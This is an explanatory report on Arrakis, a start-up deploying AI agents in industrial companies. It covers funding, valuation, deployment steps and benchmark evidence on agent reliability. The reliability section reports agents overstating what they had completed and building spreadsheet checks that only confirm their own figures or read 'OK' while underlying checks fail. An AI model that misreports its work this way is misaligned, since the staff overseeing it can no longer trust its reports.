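# Arrakis: the London start-up selling AI agents to industrial companies

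## What is Arrakis, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Arrakis is a start-up in London and Paris that builds AI agents for industrial companies and installs them in the systems those companies already use. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using other software, to finish a task. The tasks Arrakis has in mind belong to the running of a business that makes or moves physical goods: buying parts, say, or keeping track of cash. It names aerospace, energy, logistics, manufacturing, construction and telecommunications as its markets. Rafael Quintanilla, formerly an investor at the venture capital firm Accel, started the company with a handful of co-founders in January 2026. (Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to pay for the rest.)

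Arrakis spent its first six months in stealth, hiring, selling and raising money without publicity. That ended on 22 July 2026, when it announced a $30 million investment led by the venture firm Blossom Capital and said it had raised about $38 million in total since its founding.

Almost all public information about the company comes from three texts published that day: the press release, a blog post by the Accel partner who backed the company, and *Arrakis, betting AI’s biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work*, an article by *Fortune*'s AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026). Kahn's article is the only one by an outsider, and it relies largely on an interview with Quintanilla, the chief executive. Other outlets mostly repeated these three texts.

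### The two funding rounds

Start-ups raise money in rounds, selling new shares to a group of investors each time. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. The seed round comes first and typically pays for building a product and finding the first customers. Accel led Arrakis's $7.5 million seed round. A Series A is usually the first large round after that, and pays for expansion. Blossom Capital led Arrakis's $30 million Series A, and Accel invested again, alongside GFC, MainObject and Rerail. The two rounds total $37.5 million, which the company rounds to "around $38 million".

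The seed round is oddly hard to date. The Next Web's *Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million* has it closing in March, and Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Datadog leaders back AI deployment startup Arrakis* also puts Accel's investment in that month. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission points to April. According to Innolope's *Arrakis Corp*, a web page that reproduces the main entries, a Delaware company of that name with a New York address reported on 20 April that it had raised $7,330,802 of an intended $7,375,802. The only executive on the filing is Quintanilla, under his full name, so this is almost certainly the same business. (The German version of the press release, Arrakis (2026), went out under another name, Arrakis Technologies, Inc., and nothing public explains how the two relate.)

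US companies file this notice, called a Form D, within 15 days of first selling shares in a private offering. If Arrakis filed on time, it made its first sale no earlier than 5 April. The parties may have agreed terms in March and signed in April, or the filing may have been late. The sum is also about $170,000 short of $7.5 million, which rounding or a late investor could explain. Although Arrakis was in stealth, anyone searching the commission's records could have found the company, its founder and the size of its seed round three months before the announcement.

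The April date also helps explain why accounts differ on how long the fundraising took. Arrakis claimed in its press release to have raised the money "in just six months", while Tech.eu reported just over three. Both can be right, since about six months passed between the founding and the announcement, and three between the Form D and the announcement. A seed round in March would make the shorter period nearer four months.

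The Series A valued Arrakis at $140 million post-money, Quintanilla told Kahn. A post-money valuation is a company's value just after an investment, including the new money. Without the $30 million raised in the round, Arrakis was valued at $110 million, its pre-money valuation. The round's investors received about 21% of the company ($30 million divided by $140 million). Existing shareholders' stakes shrank by the same percentage, which investors call dilution, so a 10% holding before the round became about 7.9% after it. How Blossom, Accel and the others divided the 21% is not public, nor is the size of the stake Accel already held from the seed round.

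The $140 million valuation comes only from *Fortune*, which The Next Web credits for it. It isn't in the press release or Accel's blog post. It is probably accurate, since Quintanilla gave it on the record and his investors know the true number. But it is a less exact measure of a company's worth than a stock market value, because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share, and the newest shares in a venture round usually carry extra rights, such as a first claim on the proceeds of a sale.

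### How the round compares

This was a large Series A for 2026, though far from the largest. In July, Peter Walker (2026) published medians in *Carta Data LinkedIn* from more than 1,000 recent rounds, at all stages, by software companies that keep their shareholder records with Carta. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* reports first-quarter medians from PitchBook, a data company, and the US National Venture Capital Association.

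| Series A | Money raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, July 2026 | $30M | $110M | $140M | 21% |
| Median software company on Carta, first half of 2026 (Walker) | $14.4M | about $66M | $80M | 18% |
| Median in PitchBook's data, first quarter of 2026 (GamesBeat) | $19.6M | $62M | about $82M | about 24% |

The entries marked "about" come from adding, subtracting or dividing the published medians. They are approximate because the company with the median valuation may not be the one that raised the median sum. The $80 million appears to be post-money, since $14.4 million is 18% of it, which matches the dilution figure, but Walker does not label it as post-money either.

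Arrakis raised $30 million, about twice Walker's median and one and a half times PitchBook's, at roughly 1.7 times the usual valuation. It sold an ordinary share of the company. If it had sold only 18% for that amount, its post-money valuation would have been about $167 million. PitchBook's average Series A was larger than Arrakis's, at $39.6 million, because a few enormous rounds pull the average up. In the second quarter of 2026, by Walker's count, even one seed round in twenty valued the company at more than $200 million.

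These medians include companies outside AI, so they probably make Arrakis look more expensive than it was relative to its real peers. *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026), from the law firm Cravath, puts the median US pre-money valuation at Series A at $64 million for the first half of the year, 32% above 2025, and reports that investors paid more for AI companies at every stage. Valuations also vary widely within AI. Carta's *State of Private Markets*, covering the first quarter, gives a median Series A valuation of $55 million for companies outside AI and $300 million for those that train large general-purpose models. Arrakis is an AI company that builds on other firms' models, so it belongs to neither group.

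European valuations are much lower. Crowdfund Insider's *European VC Valuations Update* gives a PitchBook median of €27.1 million for Series A and B rounds combined in France and the Benelux countries in the third quarter of 2025. Arrakis's valuation is several times that. However, the median is an older figure and may be a poor comparison for a Delaware company already selling in the United States.

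The speed of the second round also fits the market. AI companies that closed rounds in the first quarter did so about half a year sooner than other companies, according to the PitchBook report that GamesBeat summarised. Walker says seed and Series A valuations were at record highs while fewer companies raised money.

All this is little evidence of how well Arrakis is doing, and the company has published no revenue figures. Some investors were demanding substantial revenue by then. Walker quotes one who had turned down a founder with $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue and $5 million expected the year after. Blossom presumably saw Arrakis's accounts before it invested, but outsiders have only the round itself as evidence of the company's performance.

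### Founders and backers

Quintanilla was a vice president at Accel, where he spent most of a year travelling in the United States, Europe and the Middle East to develop the firm's view on investing in defence and industrial resilience. He told Kahn that the wide gap he found between the technology companies Accel was funding and what he saw in industrial firms persuaded him to leave and start a company.

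The press release lists three co-founders besides Quintanilla. Haroun Beltaifa and Romain Fouilland came from Palantir, the American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms, and Mikhail Galkov was an engineer at the food-delivery company Delivery Hero. Sonali De Rycker (2026), the Accel partner behind the seed investment, names a fifth founder, Chester Thompson, in *Tackling Industrial AI’s Last Mile Problem*. UKTN's *AI startup Arrakis emerges from stealth with £22.5m round* lists four, as the press release does. Start-ups often use the title of co-founder loosely, for early employees among others, and neither Arrakis nor Accel has explained the difference. Quintanilla estimated that about half the team had worked at Palantir, including a former head of its procurement and supply-chain team. Palantir is now one of Arrakis's competitors.

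Several of the backers knew Quintanilla, or had a stake in his subject, before they invested. Accel, the clearest case, employed him, paid for the research that led to the company and then led the seed round, and De Rycker writes of having worked with him for years. Such ties are common in venture capital and can help investors, who have seen the founder at work, but they also mean that Accel's praise for Arrakis comes from a shareholder and former employer. Blossom's decision to invest is better evidence on the price, because it led the larger round and has no known earlier link to Quintanilla.

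Junaid Hussain, the founder of Cambridge Aerospace, invested his own money in Arrakis. Quintanilla had invested in Cambridge Aerospace while at Accel. Another individual backer is Olivier Pomel, chief executive of the software company Datadog, where some of Arrakis's founding team used to work.

The most surprising investor on the list is Olivier Godement, head of business products at OpenAI. He too invested personally, and OpenAI itself is not among the announced investors. OpenAI sells AI services to large companies, so it competes with Arrakis for some of the same budgets. It also supplies Arrakis, though Quintanilla told Kahn that Arrakis typically starts a project on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and later moves the customer to cheaper open-source ones. Accel is in a similar position, since Quintanilla named Anthropic among its investments. Godement may have invested because he believes,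 from experience, that big companies need help from someone other than the model's maker. It could equally be a small bet on a founder he liked. Nobody has disclosed the amount, so his investment is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Staff, customers and plans

Arrakis had roughly 15 employees and five customers at the time of the announcement, according to Kahn. The valuation is therefore $28 million per customer, which suggests that much of it rests on future growth. The press release gives neither the headcount nor the number of customers. It refers to "enterprise customers", including energy, logistics and industrial companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and claims that customers cut the time a purchase takes by 90%. The Next Web attributes that result to one client.

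None of Arrakis's customers has been publicly named. Quintanilla told Kahn that one is a shipping company listed in New York, but said that a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from identifying it. The press release mentions several customers listed in New York, but at least some must be foreign companies, because it also says that Arrakis has only just signed its first US customer. De Rycker writes of "significant customer demand across eight countries". Arrakis has five customers, so this demand must include either companies that have not signed a contract or sites that one customer runs in several countries.

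Arrakis said it would use the money to triple its staff to about 45, open offices in New York and the Middle East, and spend more on its software platform and security. Many of the new hires will probably be engineers, because the company sends its own people to work inside each customer's organisation and ties part of its fee to the results they get. Arrakis has raised $37.5 million so far, which is $2.5 million for each of its original 15 employees, or a little over $800,000 each for a team of 45.

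As of early December 2026, no further news of Arrakis seems to have appeared in public since July, including any named customer, office opening, senior hire or new filing. This is not unusual for a company of its size, and its contracts may well forbid it to name its customers. The staff and customer numbers therefore date from July, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the expansion has begun.

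## How would AI agents do an industrial company's operational work?

Most industrial companies keep their records in software they bought years ago. The main system is usually the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds orders, stock, purchases and accounts. Its sales orders record what customers want and by when, its purchase orders record what the company has agreed to buy, and its bills of materials list the parts that go into one unit of each product. Other programs schedule the factory's machines or track shipments. Companies deal with suppliers mostly by email, and use spreadsheets for whatever these tools don't cover.

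Companies usually keep the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, known as operational technology, on separate networks. Engineers often picture a company's systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, control rooms and site-wide monitoring at levels 2 and 3, and business systems such as ERP and email at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, places language models mostly in the top two levels. Narrower predictive models, which might flag a failing pump, are typical lower down.

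People still do much of the work between these systems by hand. For example, a planner who spots a valve shortage in the scheduling program checks the stock in the ERP system and emails three suppliers. The quotes come back in three formats, so the planner copies them into a spreadsheet, asks a manager for approval, types a purchase order into the ERP system and later chases the delivery. Connecting two of these programs is a project in itself, and an upgrade to either can break the link. Ordinary automation also needs fixed formats and rules, so it can do little with an email offering 40 valves now and the rest after Easter.

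Some of the rules aren't recorded in any system. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) points out that people who use a spreadsheet daily know which tab is out of date and which figure the finance department trusts, which a newcomer can rarely tell from the file. An AI model can read the supplier's email, but it can't know that a tab is out of date until somebody explains it.

### A layer over the old software

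Arrakis calls its product an AI "operating system" for industrial companies. The term is a metaphor, because a real operating system, such as Windows, runs a computer's hardware, and every other program depends on it. Arrakis said in its press release that its agents do not replace a customer's existing systems, which spares the customer a years-long migration. The ERP system remains the official record, so if the customer switched the agents off, its orders and accounts should still be there, and staff would go back to copying data between programs.

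An agent works in a loop. The AI model receives a task, instructions and a list of actions it may request, such as looking up stock or drafting a purchase order. It then requests one action. The software around the model, called the harness, checks the request, carries it out in the company's system and sends back the result, and the model chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. In this design the model has no direct access to the company's database, so the harness can block a forbidden action whatever the model writes.

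The harness can reach a company's software mainly through an API (a set of commands that one program accepts from another) or by operating the screens as a person would. To answer questions about business data, agents commonly turn a plain-language request into a database query, according to the survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026).

Agents can cost much more to run through a web browser than through an API. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) gave agents identical purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used ERP system, and varied how they reached it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task through the API and $17.65 through the browser, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.37 and $76.88. Claude also did worse in the browser, solving 44.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts, against 60.7% through the API. Leaving old software in place can therefore make agents more expensive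 to run, because decades-old programs are the least likely to have a good API. Arrakis says its customers still rely on such programs.

### From mapping the work to running the agent

Arrakis appears to have published no technical documentation. Outsiders can only infer its method from the July announcement, Quintanilla's interview and two job adverts, Jack and Jill's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer at Arrakis Technologies* and Built In's *Founding Forward Deployed Engineer (+ Equity) at Arrakis Technologies*. A recruitment company wrote both adverts, so they are better evidence of what the engineers do than of how the software works.

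A deployment of this kind usually goes through the following steps. Arrakis has described some of them.

1. **Map the workflow.** Engineers watch people do the job and write down each step, exception and approval. The Jack and Jill advert has Arrakis's engineers doing this alongside the customer's front-line teams.
2. **Connect the data.** The engineers link the agent to the ERP system, bank feeds, mailboxes and files it needs, and settle which source wins when two disagree. Built In asks for experience of connecting APIs, databases and language models.
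3. **Set permissions.** The customer decides what the agent may read, what it may draft and what it may change without approval. It might read every supplier's prices and draft any order, but send none. Arrakis has not described its own controls.
4. **Run it beside the staff.** The agent drafts and a person approves. The old process continues until the new one has earned some trust.
5. **Correct the drafts.** Staff fix errors, ideally giving a reason. Quintanilla described this step to Kahn, and the recruiter's advert mentions rapid changes in response to plant managers and traders.
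6. **Store the corrections.** The system keeps each lesson in a form that it can apply next time.
7. **Test.** Engineers rerun old cases with known answers, to see whether a change fixed one error and caused another. Arrakis has said nothing specific about its tests.
8. **Widen.** The customer lets the agent act alone on routine cases, or gives it a neighbouring task.

Arrakis says it can do all this "in weeks, not quarters". That is plausible for a single spreadsheet with one team of users, but less plausible for a purchasing department with thousands of suppliers. The company hasn't said what it counts as deployed.

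### The shipping company's cash forecast

Arrakis has given the most detail about its project for the shipping company listed in New York, which aimed to give the company a daily view of its cash flow instead of a monthly one. Arrakis's engineers rebuilt the spreadsheet that the company's operators already used, and AI now fills in the data. Quintanilla told Kahn that as the operators correct the system, it "learns and starts to codify the knowledge of those operators". Neither gave an error rate or said how much time the staff save, and Kahn describes the daily view as a goal but doesn't say whether the company has reached it.

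Moving from a monthly to a daily forecast makes the date of every payment matter. A monthly total is the same whether a customer pays on the 4th or the 11th. Experienced staff tend to know these dates, and the ERP system often has them wrong.

The figures in this example are invented. A shipping company begins Monday with $4.0 million in the bank and wants to keep at least $1.0 million there. The agent reads the unpaid invoices and bills and drafts a forecast for the week. An operator then corrects one entry.

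| Invented figures, $ million | Paid out | Received (agent's draft) | Closing cash (agent's draft) | Received (corrected) | Closing cash (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Tuesday | 0.4 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Wednesday | 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Thursday | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Friday | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The wrong entry is the $1.8 million customer payment on Wednesday. The invoice falls due that day, and the ERP system contains no other payment date. The operator knows that this customer always pays a week late, and moves the payment to the following Wednesday. This lowers the forecast closing balance for Thursday, when a large fuel bill goes out, from $2.3 million to $0.5 million. The company now has three days to draw on a credit line or ask the fuel supplier for more time. Without the correction, it would probably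 have noticed the missing money on Wednesday evening.

The operator has changed one cell, and the change alone doesn't reveal the reason. The customer may always pay late, or only this time, or a clerk may have typed the wrong due date. A well-designed system asks, and then stores something like this:

> Expect Customer A to pay seven days after the due date. Use this only in cash forecasts, and leave the due date in the ERP system unchanged. The treasury desk added this note on Monday. Check it against the next three payments.

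Engineers can test the rule on past invoices before the agent uses it. If 11 of Customer A's last 12 payments came about a week late, the rule is sound. If only the latest one did, the rule would add a new error to every future forecast. Once the rule is in place, the next time the agent drafts an entry for Customer A, it finds the rule, moves the expected payment a week later and notes why.

The stored rule in this example is a piece of text. Quintanilla's word "codify" suggests something similar, but De Rycker writes that Arrakis also "tunes models on each company's operational corpus", which means training a model further on the customer's records. Staff can read a written rule, delete it when the customer starts paying on time, and keep it when they switch to another AI model. Training can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, but staff can't look up what the model has learned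 about Customer A, and engineers would have to repeat at least some of the training for a new model. Arrakis promises its customers that they can change models, which is easier with written rules, though it may well use both methods.

Cash forecasting is a sensible first job for an agent, because the bank statement soon shows which entries in the forecast were wrong. Many other tasks have no such check. For example, a buyer may never learn that a different supplier would have been cheaper.

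Even so, if the sheet has 300 entries a day and the agent gets 98% of them right, six are wrong every day. Staff would save little time by checking all 300, but if they check only the largest entries, they will miss any errors in the rest. They may also check less as the agent improves, which would leave it fewer corrections to learn from.

### Why the work starts at headquarters

Quintanilla told Kahn that Arrakis's approach "always starts with HQ" and moves to field operations once the customer wants it there. He presented this as a way to prove the product's value. Starting at headquarters is also practical, because the ERP system, the finance team and the executives who approve the budget are there. Field sites are more likely to have old equipment with incompatible data formats, on networks that the customer has deliberately cut off from the office.

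Mistakes at headquarters also do less harm, at least for tasks like the cash forecast. An operator can fix a wrong line in a forecast in a minute. A wrong purchase order costs money, though the supplier may agree to cancel it. A maintenance job on the wrong date can stop a production line or hold a ship in port. A wrong command to a valve or a crane can injure someone, and nobody can undo that. People may also have days to catch a bad forecast, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences equipment, a problem can escalate before operators are aware of it.

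The damage from an error depends more on what the agent is allowed to do than on where it runs. The adverts mention commodity trading floors, which are offices, and tell engineers that their work will drive "million-dollar decisions in real-time". An agent that helps a depot order spare parts works in the field but can do much less damage. Arrakis has not said that its agents control machinery, and the results it has publicised concern purchasing and finance. Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy*, on agents in the chipmaker's own facilities, describes people keeping the decisions that involve safety or need judgement, while AI does routine pattern recognition and forecasting. That division of labour would suit both offices and the field.

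### How reliable are agents at this work?

No one has published an independent test of Arrakis's agents. But researchers have tested other agents on similar work, and the results are a reason for people to keep checking what agents do.

The best-known industrial test, IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), contains 141 maintenance tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units that cool a data centre. The agents could consult 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how such equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. One task was to predict a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller had been off for days, so the right response was to report that there was too little data for a forecast. Another AI model marked the answers, after the researchers had compared its marks with human experts' marks on 40 tasks.

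GPT-4.1 did best of the seven models, completing 65% of the tasks when a supervising agent called on specialist agents one step at a time. When it had to plan all the steps in advance, it completed 38%.

Tests from 2026 come closer to the office work Arrakis has described. Rana and Ivanov built ERP-Bench, the set of Odoo tasks, with the help of ten people who run or install ERP systems. In a typical task, an agent has to fill customers' orders on time at the lowest cost by using stock, buying parts or scheduling production. A program then checks the records the agent leaves. Garre and colleagues asked agents 70 questions about workplace spreadsheets, 17 of them from manufacturing, energy and logistics. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a test in which agents built 101 financial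 spreadsheets from scratch.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench (Patel and colleagues) | 2025 or earlier | Best model completed 65% of tasks |
| ERP-Bench (Rana and Ivanov) | Spring 2026 | Agents kept every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best plan in 17.4% |
| GDP.xlsx (Garre and colleagues) | September 2026 | Best model passed 38.3% of attempts; the median was 19.3% |
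| MBABench-2.0 (Poeltl and colleagues) | Autumn 2026 | Best agent passed 16% of tasks |

None of these is the failure rate that a customer of Arrakis should expect. The models in the first two tests are well behind today's. The ERP-Bench figures are averages that include weak models and agents that click through screens. The spreadsheet questions all come from work in which AI had already failed the professionals who wrote them, and one missed item fails the whole answer. MBABench-2.0 requires agents to meet detailed layout standards as well as get the numbers right. On numbers alone, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty. The shipping project is also easier than building a spreadsheet from nothing, because Arrakis's engineers rebuilt the sheet and the AI only fills it in.

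In ERP-Bench, agents that followed all the rules usually made near-optimal decisions, scoring 93.4 out of 100 on average. Most failures came from breaking an explicit rule, such as a deadline or a limit on suppliers. This is fairly good news for a company like Arrakis, because ordinary software can check many such rules before an order goes out.

Misunderstandings and poor judgement are harder to catch. A formula would not detect them, though an operator who knows the business might. Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the wrong calculations to misread instructions, as when agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another 28% came from poor professional judgement, such as repaying debt only out of cash and leaving an agreed credit line unused. The best agents made far fewer technical slips than the others, but no fewer errors of these two kinds. In one task set by Garre and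 colleagues, an agent recommended two products as ready when only one was cleared, because it had missed a tab showing who handled each certification.

Staff also can't rely on an agent's own report that its work is sound. In about 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed. In the financial spreadsheets, agents often wrote checks that could only confirm their own figures, and dozens of workbooks had a summary cell that could read "OK" while some of the underlying checks were broken. Staff therefore need to check a cash forecast against a figure from outside the spreadsheet, such as the bank balance.

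Careful preparation helps a good deal. When the IBM researchers let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) reorganised the data behind an earlier version of the same test into a graph, a database that stores the links between machines, sensors and faults. GPT-4 then only had to write queries, and its score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Both work for the company that makes the graph database, so they had an interest in the result, but it supports the view that connecting the data properly is worth the effort.

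Results also vary widely from job to job. On additional tasks, the IBM agents succeeded on only 26.7% of those about compressor faults on metro trains, but were more than 90% correct on 42 tasks from a system already in daily use. That favours starting with one narrow job, as Arrakis says it does. Two broader tests, *EnterpriseBench* (2026) and *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026), found that agents were not yet dependable across different business tasks. *EnterpriseBench* includes a simulation of stock control with delayed feedback.

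Agents are improving quickly, however. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. But freelance projects end when the client has the finished work, so the index does not test whether an agent can update a live ERP system every day for months, stay within its permissions and remember what staff have told it.

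### Who is responsible for mistakes?

If an agent orders the same part twice, the contract between the customer and the agent's supplier will normally decide who bears the loss. Arrakis's contracts are private. The fullest official advice for physical equipment is guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and isn't law.

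The paper says that people remain responsible for physical safety, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It advises operators to keep a person involved wherever AI can affect equipment, to test the AI away from live systems first, and to make sure the plant can fall back on manual control or conventional automation. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from an employee's.

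All this would allow an agent to read a day's pump data and suggest a repair date, but not to open a valve unsupervised. The agencies also tell operators to specify in the contract how a supplier may use their data. Arrakis says that customers keep ownership of their data and that it never uses the data to train models for third parties. This addresses one of the agencies' concerns, but it doesn't cover where the data is stored or who can see it.

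The European Union's AI Act does impose legal duties, and it can reach suppliers outside the EU that sell there. Its heaviest requirements for industrial companies, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to uses that it classes as high-risk. Three kinds matter most here:

- **Critical infrastructure:** AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
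- **Employment:** AI that screens job applicants, influences promotion or dismissal, monitors workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.
- **Regulated products:** AI that is a safety component of certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the AI Act and gave companies more time to prepare. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for infrastructure and employment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

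The amendment took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, so a manufacturer should not need a second conformity assessment, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. But the European Commission has to write most of that regime's requirements into the EU's machinery rules, according to the legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

Most of the back-office work that Arrakis has described falls outside the high-risk class. An agent that forecasts cash, compares suppliers' quotes or drafts purchase orders is not a safety component and makes no decisions about employees. If the same system began to assign shifts based on each worker's past performance, it would probably become high-risk. The Act's duty on AI literacy already applies to every class of system, so Arrakis and its customers in the EU must take measures to help the staff who use these agents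 understand them.

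## Can cheaper models in better software replace the leading ones?

The cheaper models that Arrakis moves its customers to, after starting on OpenAI's or Anthropic's, are open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own or rented machines. Arrakis wraps these models in what Quintanilla calls a "fat harness", and he told Kahn that this improves quality two to four times while cutting token costs by roughly 70%. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppliers charge for each token that a model reads or writes.)

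Quintanilla gave no data, example of a task, measure of quality or baseline for the comparison. The Next Web repeated the figures without adding evidence, and De Rycker's blog post does not include them.

The claim would be impressive if he compared an open-weight model in Arrakis's harness with a leading model in an equally good harness. But he may have compared it with the same open-weight model in a basic harness, which would show only that Arrakis's software is useful.

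The claim about quality could refer to the error rate, since a fall from 8% to between 2% and 4% would fit it. Quality can't mean the share of tasks done correctly unless the first system was poor, because a system that already gets 60% of its answers right can't get twice as many right.

### Choosing a model for each task

Arrakis describes its platform as model-agnostic, meaning it can swap one AI model for another. It hasn't explained how it decides when to swap, but the usual method is to test several models on past cases with known answers from the customer's files, such as 300 supplier quotes and the prices a buyer took from them. Engineers set a passing mark for each type of task and use the cheapest model that passes. They repeat the tests when a new model comes out or a supplier withdraws an old one. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that companies will use open models mainly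 in this way, picking one that is good enough for a narrow job.

The figures in this example are invented. The open-weight model costs a tenth as much as the leading one.

| Task | Passing mark | Open-weight model | Leading model | Daily cost before | Daily cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices from suppliers' quotes | 97% | 98% | 99% | $50 | $5 |
| Match invoices to purchase orders | 97% | 97% | 99% | $30 | $3 |
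| Replan purchases after a late shipment | 90% | 71% | 93% | $20 | $20 |

The bill falls from $100 a day to $28. Replanning, which the open-weight model couldn't do well enough, goes from 20% of the bill to 71%.

Such tests need many cases. If a model gets 47 out of 50 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, which is too wide a range to show whether it meets a 97% target. With 470 out of 500, the range narrows to between 92% and 96%. A model can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, put 294 questions to 14 models twice with identical settings, and 5.37% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

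Lee's study is also good evidence that the method can save money. Lee sorted the questions into 21 groups by task type and language, and chose one fixed model for each group. This produced 262 right answers for $3.33, while the best single model produced 245 for $7.69. Lee picked the models using the same questions he scored them on, which makes the result look better than it should. Even so, the saving was 57% and the gain in correct answers only 7%, so the study supports Quintanilla much more strongly on cost than on quality.

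Some programs choose a model for each question, but *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent ones, including widely used commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark the best single model scored 68.0, the best automatic chooser scored 71.9, and a perfect choice made with hindsight would have scored 91.6. An industrial company with a few dozen recurring tasks probably loses little by using a fixed table that assigns a model to each task.

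### What a harness can add

A harness can make up for some of a cheaper model's weaknesses. It can find the relevant clause in a supplier's contract, so that the model doesn't have to search 80 pages, and it can give the model tools such as a calculator. If a draft order breaks one of the customer's rules, the harness can return it to the model with the reason. After a second failure, it can pass the job to a stronger model. "Fat" presumably means that Arrakis's harness does a lot of this, though Quintanilla didn't define it.

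Some of the evidence is as dramatic as his claim. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in a harness designed for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. So changing the harness can make a two- to four-fold difference, at least with 2025 models and when the comparison is with a general-purpose harness.

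When researchers compare several good harnesses, the differences are much smaller. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which uses investment banking tasks and so is closer to what Arrakis does, also found that the harness had a fairly modest effect on quality, but a large effect on running time and cost.

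According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), the gains from an elaborate harness generally shrink as models improve, although very weak models may be unable to use one at all. This helps a company that wants to move customers to cheaper models now. But open-weight models are improving, so Arrakis's harness may add less to next year's models.

Adding more to a harness doesn't always help either. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that complexity doesn't predict how well a harness works, and that a minimal one with well-chosen commands can do nearly as well as a full framework. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which developers cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

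A harness that suits one model may not suit its replacement. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses. One Qwen model did best of the four, at 93.6%, when a reviewer checked its work, but worst, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules itself. A newer DeepSeek model did about equally well in all five. The sample was too small to settle the exact order, but an engineer who swaps models would be wise to retest the whole system.

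### How large is the saving?

The saving depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the share of the token bill that moves to the cheaper model, *r* the cheaper model's price per token divided by the old model's, and *k* the number of tokens the new arrangement uses for each one the old arrangement used on the same work. If the old bill was 1, then:

> new bill = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r* × *k*

In the purchasing example, *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, so the new bill is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original. If the new harness doubled the number of tokens, the bill would be 0.36 of the original, a saving of 64%.

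To save 70%, a customer must move a share of 0.7 ÷ (1 − *r* × *k*) to cheaper models. That share depends heavily on which models the engineers compare. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models cost about 84% less per token than closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves. In Lee's price list from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.435 and $0.87. Kimi K3, a stronger one from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $2.60 and $13.

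| Price ratio *r* | Share to move if token use stays the same | Share to move if token use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (round figure) | 78% | 87.5% |
| 0.087 (DeepSeek V4 Pro against Opus 5, tokens read) | 77% | 85% |
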